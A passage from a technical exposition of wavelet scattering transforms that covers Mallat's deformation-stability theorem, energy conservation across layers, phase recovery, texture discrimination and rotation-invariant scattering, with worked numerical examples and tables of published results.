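This is the version that applies to software. Mallat suggests m = 4 for images and audio because paths of more than three wavelets carry negligible energy for these signals.

For images confined to a fixed region, the first term can also be dropped if 2^J is at least ‖τ‖/‖∇τ‖. The bound is then a constant times ‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖, which is the stability condition Bruna and Mallat ask for plus a second-derivative term. But when an image N pixels wide is stretched from its left edge, ‖τ‖/‖∇τ‖ equals N, so the window must be at least as wide as the image.

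### How the proof works

Let L_τ stand for the operation of warping, so that L_τ x = x_τ. Mallat inserts an intermediate object between the two representations, namely the coefficients of the original image, warped after the fact. The triangle inequality gives

‖S_J L_τ x − S_J x‖ ≤ ‖L_τ S_J x − S_J x‖ + ‖S_J L_τ x − L_τ S_J x‖.

The first term on the right compares the coefficient maps with warped copies of themselves. These maps are averages over a wide window, so the argument for shifts applies with little change. If no point moves by more than ‖τ‖, an average changes by at most 4‖∇φ‖₁ · 2^(−J)‖τ‖ times the norm of its input. The factor 4 allows for places where the warp compresses the plane. This bound gives the first term of K(τ).

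The second term is a commutator, the difference between warping before filtering and warping after. Convolution commutes exactly with shifts, so for a wavelet of width w, only the variation of the displacement across that width causes an error. The displacement varies by at most w‖∇τ‖, which is a fraction ‖∇τ‖ of the width whatever w is. Each scale therefore contributes an error of order ‖∇τ‖. This uniformity across scales comes from making bandwidth proportional to frequency, and Fourier amplitudes lack it.

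There are infinitely many scales, however, and adding up equal errors from all of them would give infinity. Mallat deals with wide, intermediate and narrow wavelets separately:

- For very wide wavelets, the displacement cannot vary by more than ‖Δτ‖ in total. The relative error is therefore at most of order ‖Δτ‖/w, which halves with every doubling of the width, and the sum converges.
- Between width 1 and width ‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖ there are about log₂(‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖) scales. Each costs ‖∇τ‖, and this is where the logarithm comes from.
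- Across a narrow wavelet, the warp is almost a linear map. The departure from linearity costs about w‖Hτ‖, which halves at each finer scale and adds up to a multiple of ‖Hτ‖. The linear part still costs ‖∇τ‖ at every one of infinitely many scales.

The difficult step of the proof is bounding the total error across scales. Because the wavelets integrate to zero, the errors at two different scales are nearly orthogonal, and their overlap halves with each octave between the scales. Cotlar's lemma, a standard tool for sums of nearly orthogonal operators, then bounds the total by a constant multiple of ‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖, however many scales there are.

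So far this concerns the linear wavelet transform. The modulus commutes with every warp and is nonexpansive, so including it does not increase the commutator. To get from S_J L_τ x to L_τ S_J x, Mallat then moves the warp through the cascade one layer at a time. Moving it past layer n adds an error of at most the wavelet commutator times ‖U_n x‖. The remaining layers are nonexpansive, so they cannot enlarge this error. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the errors from each layer, which explains the sum over layers in the theorem and the factor m in its finite version. If each layer could instead double a distance, an error from the first layer of a ten-layer network could be 512 times larger at the output.

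### What the bound is worth in numbers

For a one-pixel shift, the gradient and second derivative of τ are zero, so K(τ) = 2^(−J). Up to the constant C, this gives 1/8 at J = 3 and 1/32 at J = 5.

The bound for a warp has more terms. Suppose an image 256 pixels wide stretches by 1 per cent from its left edge, and J = 5. The right edge moves by 2.56 pixels, so the first term is 2.56/2⁵ = 0.08. With the logarithm to base 2, which counts scales, the second term is 0.01 × log₂(2.56/0.01) = 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. The second-derivative term is zero inside the image. With three layers, the bound is 3 × (0.08 + 0.08) × C = 0.48 C times the norm of the image.

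Mallat never gives a value for C. If it were 1, the coefficients could change by up to ‖x‖/2, which is a lot for a stretch that a viewer would hardly notice. If it were above about 4, the inequality would hold trivially, because two representations of norm ‖x‖ are never more than 2‖x‖ apart. The constant for plain shifts is easy to extract from the proof, as above, but the one for the wavelet commutator comes from a long chain of estimates in which C stands for different constants from line to line. The theorem therefore shows that halving the stretch halves the bound, for all images and at all frequencies, but it doesn't give the bound a numerical value, so the actual size of the change has to be measured.

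The bound's scaling with the size of the deformation cannot be improved. A stretch of size s changes the norm of an image x by at least (s/2)‖x‖. A scattering transform with admissible wavelets preserves norms, so its output must change by at least as much. Mallat concludes that the distance between the scattering transforms of an image and its stretched copy is of order ‖∇τ‖‖x‖. The same lower bound applies to any other representation that preserves norms.

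### What the coefficients keep

A bound on the size of a change leaves open what form the change takes, and for a linear classifier the form matters. Mallat has a second theorem about this. Under the same hypotheses,

‖S_J x_τ − S_J x + τ·∇S_J x‖ ≤ C · (‖U_0 x‖ + ‖U_1 x‖ + …) · K′(τ),

where K′(τ) is K(τ) with 2^(−2J)‖τ‖² in place of 2^(−J)‖τ‖. The coefficients change by −τ·∇S_J x, which is linear in the displacement, plus a remainder. For the 1 per cent stretch, the displacement term of the remainder is 0.08² = 0.0064 instead of 0.08.

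The other terms of the remainder, including the 0.08 from the gradient, do not change. The theorem therefore shows that scattering linearises the local displacement caused by a warp, but only that it keeps the effect of the stretching small. The claim that scattering "linearises deformations" is slightly stronger than what this inequality proves.

The coefficients therefore also retain information about a small displacement. At each position, τ(u) has two unknown coordinates, and every channel gives one approximate linear equation for them. With J = 3 and eight directions, there are 217 equations. If at least two of them are independent, one can solve for the displacement, and Mallat suggests using this to estimate motion between video frames. To discard the displacement, a linear classifier has to be insensitive to changes along the directions of the derivatives ∇S_J x.

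| Change to the image | What happens to it | Form it takes in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Shift much shorter than 2^J | Mostly removed | A change of order \|c\|/2^J |
| Small smooth warp | Linearised, not removed | A small change, nearly linear in the local displacement |
| Shift of about 2^J or more | Kept | The coefficient maps shift by the same amount |
| Large rotation | Kept | The maps rotate, and energy moves to the channels for the new directions |

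Small rotations can be treated as deformations. A rotation by an angle a has a gradient of size 2 sin(a/2), which is 0.17 for 10 degrees and reaches the theorem's limit of 1/2 at 29 degrees. It is often right for a representation to keep information about large rotations. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting whether a tropical cyclone will intensify rapidly. The storm's motion makes it lopsided, so its orientation carries information that a fully rotation-invariant representation would discard.

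### Is any of this special to scattering?

A sceptic can reply that stability to deformations is cheap. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* describes a line of work, which includes papers by Wiatowski and Bölcskei and by Koller and colleagues, that obtains it in two short steps. The first step forgets the network and looks only at the input. If the image x is smooth enough to have a slope of finite energy, and the warp is small, then

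‖x_τ − x‖ ≤ 2 ‖τ‖ ‖∇x‖.

The second step applies nonexpansiveness, which gives ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ 2‖τ‖‖∇x‖ for every nonexpansive Φ. The bound doesn't depend on wavelets, a modulus or layers. It holds even for raw pixels, where Φ is the identity, and raw pixels are not a model of invariance.

The smoothness requirement is also mild. Wiatowski and Bölcskei treat signals with a limited range of frequencies and signals with a limited slope, and others have treated cartoon-like images, which are smooth apart from edges. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* shows that a penalty on high frequencies that grows only logarithmically is enough to give some bound that goes to zero with ‖τ‖.

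These bounds are weak because they grow with both the displacement ‖τ‖ and the roughness of the image. The bound for a ten-pixel shift is ten times the bound for a one-pixel shift, and no choice of window reduces it, whereas Mallat's theorem has ‖τ‖/2^J in place of ‖τ‖. For a wave that repeats every 400 pixels, ‖∇x‖ is 0.016‖x‖, and a one-pixel shift gives a bound of 0.03‖x‖. For a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, the same shift gives 3.1‖x‖, which is worse than the trivial limit of 2‖x‖. The m-layer version of Mallat's theorem does not depend on the roughness of the image.

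The objection holds only for smooth images and small displacements, where stability is no evidence in favour of scattering over any other nonexpansive map. Scattering differs from those maps on fine detail and on displacements of several pixels, which are also the cases where recognition is hard.

### How rough a warp can be

Mallat's theorem assumes that τ has two continuous derivatives. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* summarises a result by Nicola and Trapasso (2023), who asked how much of this smoothness is necessary. They measure the smoothness of τ by a number γ. For γ between 0 and 1, the displacements of two points a small distance r apart differ by at most a multiple of r^γ. For γ between 1 and 2, the gradient exists and satisfies the same kind of bound with exponent γ − 1. They prove that wavelet scattering remains stable for every γ above 1 and that instabilities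 arise for every γ below 1. Neither range includes γ = 1.

The proof sketched above suggests why the limit falls there. The effect of the deformation on a wavelet of width w depends on how much τ varies across the wavelet, relative to w. This ratio is w^γ/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks if γ is below 1. With γ = 1/2 and a wavelet one hundredth of a unit wide, the displacement can vary by a tenth of a unit, ten times the width of the wavelet. The second-derivative term in K(τ) is thus stronger than necessary, but τ must still be more than just continuous.

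### Filters thinner than wavelets

The remaining hypothesis concerns the filters. Curvelets represent edges with fewer coefficients than wavelets do, which makes them a natural choice for a scattering transform, but small warps can push energy across their thinner bands. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering*, from July 2026, determines how this affects stability in two dimensions. It considers filters centred at frequency R whose bands are about R^α long in the radial direction and R^β wide across it, with 0 ≤ β ≤ α ≤ 1. Wavelets have α = β = 1, curvelets have α = 1 and β = 1/2, and Gabor filters, whose bands have the same size at every frequency, have α = β = 0.

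A warp needs a gradient of R^β/R = R^(−(1−β)) to push a component at frequency R out of a band of width R^β. For curvelets at R = 10,000, the band is 100 wide, so a gradient of 0.01 is enough. At R = 1,000,000, the required gradient falls to 0.001. For wavelets, it is of order one at every frequency.

The instability theorem applies to filters that vanish outside their bands and behave regularly inside them. Whenever β is below 1, there are smooth signals of norm one, and smooth warps confined to a bounded region, such that the warps and all their derivatives shrink to zero while the first-order coefficients of the original and warped signals stay a fixed distance apart. The construction places a signal's frequencies in a small disc inside one band. A slight rotation moves the disc out of every band it touched, so one channel's output drops from a definite positive value to zero. Cutting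 off the warp far from the signal keeps it within a bounded region and barely changes the result.

Extra layers cannot fix this, since the distance over all outputs is at least the distance over the first-order ones. The linear filters already fail to commute with the warps, so the modulus is not the cause. Excluding signals for which the sum ‖U_0 x‖ + ‖U_1 x‖ + … is large does not help either, because the sum stays below a fixed limit in these counterexamples. Mallat's inequality is therefore false for thin bands, whatever the constant.

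Smoother images restore stability, and the theorem identifies exactly how much smoother. Let ‖x‖_s be the norm of x after multiplying each frequency component x̂(ω) by (1 + |ω|²)^(s/2). It is finite if, in a fractional sense, s derivatives of the image have finite energy. For suitably regular filters with β below 1 and warps with ‖∇τ‖ bounded below 1,

‖S x_τ − S x‖ ≤ C (‖τ‖ + ‖∇τ‖) ‖x‖_(1−β),

where S is the transform with a fixed window. If s is smaller than 1 − β, no bound proportional to the size of the warp can hold with ‖x‖_s on the right. The number 1 − β is the critical Sobolev threshold (these norms are called Sobolev norms). In words, the thinner the bands, the faster the high frequencies of an image must die away before small warps are sure to have small effects.

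The bound for curvelet scattering requires the image to have half a derivative. Images with ideal sharp edges, which curvelets represent best, narrowly fail this requirement because their norm ‖x‖_s is finite only for s below 1/2. For Gabor filters, the bound requires a full derivative. The input-level bound, which holds for any nonexpansive map, requires the same, so the architecture doesn't reduce the smoothness needed. The architecture does help when the filters require less than a full derivative. For an image with half a derivative, the best input-level bound is proportional to the square root of the displacement, whereas the bound for curvelet-type filters is proportional to the displacement. Making the displacement a hundred times smaller reduces the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

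The threshold goes to zero as β approaches 1, in agreement with Mallat's theorem, which requires no derivatives of the image. But the newer proof does not include Mallat's as a limiting case, because its constants may grow without bound in that limit. Wavelets need a separate proof. With wavelets, the energy in deeper layers can also decay arbitrarily slowly, whereas with Gabor-type filters it always decays exponentially.

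## How much information survives: proofs and measurements

All the bounds so far would also hold for a transform that output only zeros. A useful representation must keep something about its input, and the easiest thing to track is energy, the squared norm. Energy measures exactly how much a cascade leaves out when it stops after a few layers. It is not the same as information, though, since the modulus keeps all the energy of a wavelet output while discarding its phase.

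### The energy balance

Assume wavelets with ε = 0 in the Littlewood-Paley condition, so that filtering preserves energy exactly. The modulus does not change a norm either, so the energy of layer n splits between the averages it outputs and the envelopes it passes on:

‖U_n x‖² = ‖O_n x‖² + ‖U_(n+1) x‖²,

where O_n x again stands for the outputs of layer n. Since U_0 x is the image itself, applying the identity m times gives

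‖x‖² = ‖O_0 x‖² + ‖O_1 x‖² + … + ‖O_(m−1) x‖² + ‖U_m x‖².

A transform that stops at order two therefore leaves out an energy of exactly ‖U_3 x‖². With infinitely many layers, the outputs contain all the energy if and only if the remainder ‖U_m x‖² tends to zero. With the Morlet filters, the equalities become inequalities, because at some frequencies the filtering itself loses up to a quarter of the energy.

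The balance alone does not imply that the remainder goes to zero, because energy could in principle pass from envelope to envelope forever without reaching the low frequencies that φ_J captures.

### Conditions that make the remainder vanish

Waldspurger (2016), in *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients*, gives a rough argument that the energy does reach the low frequencies kept by the averaging window. A wavelet output near frequency 2^k occupies a band about 2^k wide. Its modulus occupies a band of about the same width but centred on zero, so most of the energy is below 2^(k−1). Each layer moves the energy down by roughly an octave, so it reaches the window's range after a number of layers proportional to k.

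Mallat made this rigorous with an inequality about averages. For any window h that is nowhere negative and any frequency η,

|x ⋆ ψ_λ| ⋆ h ≥ |x ⋆ ψ_λ ⋆ h_η|, where h_η(u) = h(u) e^(iη·u).

This follows from the triangle inequality, because an average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the same average with phases inserted. Averaging the envelope therefore captures at least as much as a filter centred at η would capture from the wavelet output, and we can choose η to be the frequency where that output has most of its energy.

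Mallat's admissibility condition requires this gain to outweigh the losses. There must be a frequency η and a window ρ ≥ 0, with ρ̂(0) = 1 and |ρ̂(ω)| ≤ |φ̂(2ω)|, for which the function

Ψ̂(ω) = |ρ̂(ω − η)|² − Σ_(k≥1) k (1 − |ρ̂(2^(−k)(ω − η))|²)

has a positive total when weighted by the wavelets' energy gains. That is, the sum of Ψ̂(2^(−j) r^(−1) ω) |ψ̂(2^(−j) r^(−1) ω)|² over all scales j and rotations r must stay above some α > 0 for 1 ≤ |ω| ≤ 2. Roughly, the first term of Ψ̂ counts energy that moves down, and the sum subtracts energy that might land k octaves too high. If the condition holds, the remainder vanishes for every signal of finite energy.

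The condition is hard to check. Mallat computed α = 0.2766 for the cubic spline wavelet in one dimension. Getter (2026), in *Universal Admissibility for Scattering Transforms*, knows of no wavelet in two or more dimensions for which anyone has rigorously verified the condition, so the energy theorem went more than a decade without a confirmed example for images.

Waldspurger replaced admissibility with three simpler requirements, for signals in one dimension. The filters must not amplify any frequency. They must give positive frequencies at least as much weight as negative ones, and strictly more at some scale, which excludes real wavelets. Finally, ψ̂ must vanish slightly faster than linearly at frequency zero. Then there are constants r > 0 and a > 1 such that, for every n ≥ 2 and every real signal x,

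‖U_n x‖² ≤ ∫ |x̂(ω)|² (1 − exp(−2ω²/(r aⁿ)²)) dω.

The factor in brackets is close to zero for frequencies well below r aⁿ. A component at a tenth of r aⁿ contributes at most 2 per cent of its energy to layer n and all deeper layers combined. A digital recording has a highest frequency B, so its remainder is at most 2B²‖x‖²/(r aⁿ)², which falls exponentially with n. The theorem does not give values for r and a, so it cannot be used to predict how many layers a given recording needs. Waldspurger lists Morlet wavelets among those the theorem covers, but the Morlet formula given earlier narrowly fails the third requirement because it vanishes only linearly at zero frequency.

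### Signals that need any number of layers

Exponential decay does not require a highest frequency. Waldspurger's bound also gives it for any signal whose high frequencies die away fast enough for some fractional derivative to have finite energy. For signals of finite energy in general, however, Führ and Getter (2024), in *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow*, prove that there is no guaranteed rate at all. Take any sequence E_1 ≥ E_2 ≥ … of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly. Then some signal x has ‖x‖² = E_1 and

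‖U_N x‖² ≥ E_N/2 for every N.

With E_N = 1/log₂(N + 1), for example, the remainder is still at least 5 per cent of the signal's energy after 1,000 layers and 2.5 per cent after a million.

Führ and Getter start with a signal x_0 of norm one, whose frequencies lie within one octave, and compress it in time by factors of 2^m, which raises its frequency by m octaves. The energy of a compressed copy then has further to descend in frequency, so nearly all of it remains in the cascade after any fixed number of layers if m is large enough. They choose the copies so that at least half the energy of the k-th copy survives k layers, and space them far enough apart in frequency that no wavelet responds to two of them. They then add the copies, giving the k-th copy the energy E_k − E_(k+1). After N layers, at least half the energy of the N-th copy and all later ones remains, and the energies of those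 copies add up to E_N.

Such signals are also dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any given signal. The deformation theorem's bound for infinitely many layers contains the sum ‖U_0 x‖ + ‖U_1 x‖ + …. This sum is infinite for a dense set of signals, and the theorem does not apply to them. Führ and Getter also show that, for wavelets with a limited frequency range, the sum is finite if ∫ |x̂(ω)|² (log(e + |ω|))^(2s) dω is finite for some s > 1, a very mild requirement on high frequencies.

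Slow decay should not be a concern for digital images, because the signals that decay slowly contain arbitrarily high frequencies, which no pixel grid can record. The theorem shows that fast decay depends on how quickly the signal's components shrink as frequency increases, as well as on the architecture.

### Energy conservation without wavelets

In August 2026 Getter settled the question of which filters conserve energy, showing that any set of filters does so in any dimension if the filters satisfy the Littlewood-Paley condition exactly, are integrable, and include an averaging filter that does not vanish at frequency zero. The filters need not be wavelets, and if they are, they need not be admissible.

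The balance shows that ‖O_n x‖² is the drop in the remainder from one layer to the next. The remainder decreases and cannot go below zero, so it converges and the drops tend to zero. The averaged outputs of deep layers therefore become negligible.

Let h be an envelope and h_c its copy shifted by c. Because h is a modulus, it is nowhere negative, and neither is the overlap ⟨h, h_c⟩. Getter proves that, when averaged over short shifts, this overlap is at most a constant times the energy of the averaged output h ⋆ φ_J. The total overlap in deep layers therefore tends to zero as well. But a very short shift hardly changes x, and since the cascade is nonexpansive and commutes with shifts, it hardly changes the envelopes either. From

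‖h − h_c‖² = 2‖h‖² − 2⟨h, h_c⟩,

if both the distance and the overlap are small, then ‖h‖² is small. Summing over the layer and letting the shifts get shorter shows that the remainder tends to zero. This argument uses only the upper half of the Littlewood-Paley condition, so the remainder vanishes for Morlet filters too, even though those filters lose some energy on the way.

The guaranteed rate of decay is slow. If an image has s derivatives of finite energy, in the fractional sense used earlier, the remaining energy falls at least as fast as 1/N^s for s up to 1. An image with ideal sharp edges has s just below 1/2, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many layers. No exponential rate can hold for all such filters, because Getter builds a filter bank and a signal, both with limited frequencies, for which the decay is slower than exponential. The filters are designed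 to pass one family of envelopes almost unchanged from layer to layer, so the example has little bearing on wavelets.

This result helps the argument of Mallat's programme by removing a technical gap in the theory of scattering on images. It also weakens that argument, because energy conservation is no reason to prefer wavelets when Gabor filters and curvelets conserve energy too.

### What happens on photographs

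Bruna and Mallat measured the energy in each order on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories. They used cubic spline wavelets, subtracted each image's mean, scaled the image to norm one, and kept only frequency-decreasing paths. The table gives the average percentage of an image's energy in each order.

| J | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Orders 0 to 2 together |
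|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.3 | 21.9 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 33.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 45.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 98.8 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 57.0 | 14.4 | 1.5 | 97.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 73.4 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 95.4 |

As the window widens, energy moves from the blurred image into the higher orders. At J = 7 the order-zero output is the mean, which Bruna and Mallat had set to zero. They state that orders three and above hold less than 1 per cent of the energy, but their figures support this only up to J = 5. Order four holds 0.25 per cent at J = 7.

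Two layers of wavelets are enough for windows of up to about 32 pixels, and nearly enough for larger ones. The other reason to stop at two is the amount of computation. With eight directions and J = 7, order two has 1,344 channels, which carry 22 per cent of the energy, whereas order three would have 17,920 channels carrying 3.6 per cent. Waldspurger suggests redesigning the higher layers to make them informative, instead of adding more of the same.

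Coefficients with a small share of the energy may still be useful. At J = 3 the blurred image has three quarters of the energy but is a poor basis for telling objects apart. Classification tests are needed to show whether the second-order coefficients, which have 1.5 per cent of the energy, help.

The split of energy between orders also indicates how concentrated an image's wavelet responses are. Suppose an envelope has the value 1 at each of 100 positions. Its energy is 100, and averaging over all the positions preserves all of it. A second envelope has the value 10 at one position and zero elsewhere. Its energy is also 100, but its average is 0.1, so the averaged signal has an energy of 1 and the other 99 per cent goes to higher orders. Bruna and Mallat illustrate this with two images that have the same first-order coefficients. One is a uniform texture. The other is smooth apart from edges,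 so its wavelet responses are concentrated in a few places and its second-order coefficients are much larger.

### Phase and the difficulty of going backwards

Each modulus discards a phase at every position, but a single layer still loses little information because the wavelet transform is redundant. With three scales and eight directions, each pixel has 24 amplitudes before subsampling, and the filters overlap, so the amplitudes constrain one another.

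Waldspurger (2015) proves in *Wavelet transform modulus* that, for one-dimensional signals with no negative frequencies and wavelets from the Cauchy family, the amplitudes at just two scales determine the signal up to a constant phase factor. The proof uses the fact that the outputs of these wavelets at different scales give the values of the same holomorphic function (a function with a complex derivative) along different horizontal lines in the complex plane. The amplitudes on two such lines determine the function up to that factor.

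Some signals can be recovered less reliably than others. Waldspurger shows that, for every family of wavelets, some pairs of signals have almost identical amplitudes but stay a fixed distance apart whatever constant phase one applies. For example, if two notes are separated by a long silence, reversing the sign of the second note changes the amplitudes only for wavelets wide enough to span the silence. Waldspurger's result is compatible with Bruna and Mallat's description of the inverse of one layer as continuous, because a continuous map can still magnify errors by an unlimited factor for some inputs.

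In Waldspurger's experiments, when the wavelet transforms of two signals had nearly equal amplitudes, the transforms themselves were nearly equal around each time and frequency, up to a phase that drifted slowly except where the transform was close to zero. Theorems support a precise version of this for Cauchy wavelets. A reconstructed audio signal may differ considerably from the original in its sample values, but listeners generally cannot tell the two apart.

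Inverting the whole scattering transform is much harder, because it keeps only averages of the envelopes. Recovering the envelopes of layer n requires both their averages and the envelopes of layer n + 1, and so on down to a last layer that the transform has discarded. One can replace that layer with zeros, but according to Bruna and Mallat, the resulting error is small at first and accumulates with each inversion. Even the initial error may not be small, since at J = 7 orders zero to two leave out nearly 5 per cent of the energy, and an error of that energy has about 22 per cent of the norm.

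Counting coefficients also shows that exact inversion is sometimes impossible. With J = 5 and eight directions, the transform turns the 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 image into 681 coefficients, and a continuous map to fewer numbers cannot give every image a different output.

### Putting the phase back

Whether the lost detail matters depends on the task. Removing noise from a photograph requires a value at every pixel, so it is a hard test for a representation designed to be insensitive to small displacements. Marrakchi and Matei (2026), in *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions*, tested denoising by attaching a trained decoder to a scattering transform with fixed Morlet wavelets. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where an increase of 1 decibel means about 21 per cent less squared error.

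| Version | Decibels |
|---|---|
| Standard averaging, amplitudes only | 24.19 |
| Full resolution, with a narrower window at finer scales | 26.36 |
| The same, with phase also passed to the decoder | 27.39 |
| The same, with phase and amplitude as separate inputs | 27.41 |

Keeping full resolution helped about twice as much as keeping phase. Both changes restore information about position. The best version still scored 1.86 decibels below DnCNN, a denoising network with learned filters. It also scored below BM3D, an older method without a neural network, which reached 28.57 decibels.

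When Marrakchi and Matei scrambled the positions of the phase values sent to the decoder, performance fell by 1.26 decibels. It fell by only 0.25 when they scrambled the amplitudes, and they conclude that phase is about five times as important. This overstates the difference, because the decoder also receives smoothed amplitudes through the scattering coefficients but has no second source for phase. The gain of 1.03 decibels from adding phase is better evidence that fine position matters for denoising, as expected, but it leaves open whether a classifier needs it. Their results on outlining skin lesions come from training images alone and don't help answer that question.

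### Textures with equal spectra

Two photographs of the same gravel can show different stones, but a good representation should give them nearly the same coefficients, so exact reconstruction is the wrong goal for textures such as gravel or woven cloth. The usual model for a texture is a stationary process, a random image X whose statistics are the same at every position. Its expected scattering coefficient along a path p is the mean of U[p]X, and the windowed coefficient S_J[p]X estimates this mean from a single image.

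The classical description of a texture is its power spectrum, the average energy at each frequency. It depends only on second-order moments, which are averages of products of two pixel values. Many textures that look different have the same power spectrum. Bruna and Mallat state that scattering coefficients of order m depend on moments up to order 2^m. If each layer squared the wavelet output instead of taking its modulus, the first layer would multiply pixel values in pairs and the second would multiply them in fours. The modulus is a square root of such a product, so the correspondence is looser.

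In practice, the square root keeps a few extreme values from dominating a scattering coefficient the way they can dominate a fourth-order moment. If one value in an image is ten times the typical size, it counts 10,000 times as much in the moment, while a scattering coefficient of any order grows only in proportion to the signal.

Bruna and Mallat tested this on a photograph from the Brodatz texture collection and a Gaussian process, a type of random image completely described by its mean and power spectrum. The two had the same power spectrum, and the window was as wide as the image. They measured the squared distance from the photograph's coefficients to the mean coefficients of the Gaussian process, and divided it by the average squared distance of the Gaussian images' coefficients from that mean. A ratio of 1 means that the photograph looks like another sample of the process.

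The ratio was 1 with first-order coefficients, so they could not separate the two textures, and 5 with second-order coefficients. This is only one pair of textures, chosen to make the point, but it isolates what the second layer adds because, by construction, the power spectrum could not tell them apart.

The test only works if one image is enough to estimate the expected coefficients. Over the Brodatz collection, the total variance of the coefficients fell from 85 per cent of the texture's energy at J = 1 to 2.5 per cent at J = 7. Bruna and Mallat observed this decrease numerically for most image textures but did not prove it. The expected coefficients had 74 per cent of the energy in order one, 19 per cent in order two and 3 per cent in order three, close to the figures for photographs of objects.

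Deep layers can also carry information about rare events. Waldspurger studies a simplified cascade for a single random number X, in which each layer subtracts the mean and takes the absolute value. If X is positive, unbounded and has finite variance, the sequence of means describes how the probability of very large values decreases. Each layer subtracts a little more from the rare large values, so the means at great depth, where the layers have the least energy, come almost entirely from those values.

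### Making new textures from the coefficients

Discrimination tests show that different textures can have different coefficients. Synthesis experiments check whether signals with the same coefficients seem the same to a person. Researchers compute the coefficients of a recording, search for a new signal whose coefficients match, and listen to it.

Waldspurger reports that Bruna and Mallat synthesised sound textures from scattering coefficients in 2013. The coefficients did not determine the original recording, but they were enough to produce a plausible new sample of the same texture. For these sounds, the transform had discarded the exact arrangement of events and kept the statistics by which a listener recognises the texture. Plausibility here is a judgement by ear, and the result is weaker evidence for images of objects, where the arrangement of the parts often distinguishes one class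 from another.

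## Rotations, scale changes and symmetries between channels

A photograph of gravel shows the same texture after the camera turns by 40 degrees, but its scattering coefficients change considerably. The rotation is too large for the deformation theorem to apply. In the 2011 paper, Mallat removes rotations in the same way as shifts, with another cascade of wavelets that runs across the channels instead of the image.

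### Rotation as a shift between channels

Let x_θ(u) = x(r_(−θ) u) be the image rotated by θ, and average every coefficient over the whole image so that position drops out. The wavelet with direction θ₁ then responds to the rotated image exactly as the wavelet with direction θ₁ − θ responded to the original. The same holds at every layer, so

S x_θ(θ₁, j₁, …, θ_m, j_m) = S x(θ₁ − θ, j₁, …, θ_m − θ, j_m).

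Rotating the image therefore moves the values between channels without changing them. With eight directions covering half a turn, a rotation of 22.5 degrees moves every value to the next direction. The scales and the differences between angles, such as θ₂ − θ₁, stay the same. The channels therefore form rings of eight, and a rotation shifts the values in every ring by the same number of places. For J = 3, the 24 first-order channels form 3 rings, and the 192 second-order channels form 24, one for each combination of a pair of scales and an angle difference.

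Averaging around each ring gives an invariant but loses how the response was spread over the directions. For example, a texture with edges at 0 and 22.5 degrees might give the ring (1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0), and one with edges at 0 and 90 degrees the ring (1,0,0,0,1,0,0,0). Both average 0.25. A filter can distinguish them by subtracting from each value the one four places further around the ring. The absolute values of the differences average 0.5 for the first texture and 0 for the second. More generally, one can apply a scattering transform around the ring, using wavelets that are periodic in the angle.

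Sifre tested this on Outex, a collection of 24 textures, in *Rigid-Motion Scattering For Image Classification* (2014), a doctoral thesis supervised by Mallat. All training images had the same orientation, and the 3,840 test images were rotated by 5 to 90 degrees, so the classifier could not learn rotation invariance from examples. The error rate was 2.3 per cent with plain averaging around the rings and 1.25 per cent with angular wavelets. The best competing descriptor had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, only about 19 more misclassified images than with angular wavelets.

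The gap widened when Sifre also stretched the test images horizontally by a factor of 1.3. Scattering then had an error rate of 6.9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same competing method. One would expect this advantage from stability to deformations. Still, the test is fairly easy, because the training and test sets contain essentially the same images, rotated and cropped differently.

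### Which proofs carry over to other groups

Rotations of the plane form a compact Lie group, a group whose members vary smoothly and whose total size is finite. Mallat defines a scattering transform for functions on any such group, using wavelets that other mathematicians had constructed. Some of the theorems for the plane extend to these groups better than others.

The transform is nonexpansive on every compact Lie group, by the same proof as in the plane. Full invariance is also easy to prove, because the filters commute with the action of the group and the group has finite volume, so one can average over all of it instead of taking a limit of ever wider windows. On graphs and curved surfaces, Chew and colleagues also had to assume that the transformation preserves the measure.

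Conservation of energy is harder to prove. For rotations of the plane, Mallat reuses the earlier proof, because making a wavelet periodic samples its Fourier transform at whole-number frequencies. He leaves the question open for general compact groups, such as the rotations of three-dimensional space. The deformation bound requires wavelets on the group that are smooth and decay quickly enough, and its proof also adapts directly to rotations of the plane.

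### Why position and direction belong together

The construction so far removes position first and direction afterwards. Sifre calls such invariants separable and shows that they ignore more than they should.

The problem already arises with ordinary shifts. Taking Fourier amplitudes along every row of an image, and then along every column of the result, gives a representation that is invariant to shifts of the whole image. But the representation also stays the same when each row is shifted sideways by a different amount, even though a viewer would hardly recognise a photograph altered this way.

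For rotations, Sifre constructs two images, each from a regular grid of short horizontal strokes and a regular grid of short vertical strokes. In one image the two grids coincide, so the strokes form crosses. In the other, the grid of vertical strokes is offset by half a cell in both directions, so the strokes are separate. No shift or rotation turns one image into the other.

If the wavelets are selective enough in angle, each channel responds to only one of the two grids. Each channel of the second image is then either identical to the corresponding channel of the first or a shifted copy of it. Later layers process each channel separately, so their outputs are also identical or shifted, and averaging over position removes the shifts. The scattering coefficients of the two images are therefore equal at every order. The angular cascade receives identical inputs, so it cannot distinguish the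 images either.

Sifre proves that the equality is exact for Cauchy wavelets when there are at least six orientations. These wavelets respond only to frequencies within a cone of directions. The frequency bands of Morlet wavelets have tails, so the equality can only be approximate for them.

Comparing the directions at each position before averaging solves the problem. For example, at four neighbouring positions in the image with crosses, the horizontal and vertical responses are both (1,0,1,0). In the other image, the horizontal responses are (1,0,1,0) and the vertical ones are (0,1,0,1). Each list averages 0.5, so separate averages cannot distinguish the images. The absolute difference between the horizontal and vertical responses is 0 at every position in the first image and 1 at every position in the second.

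### The joint transform

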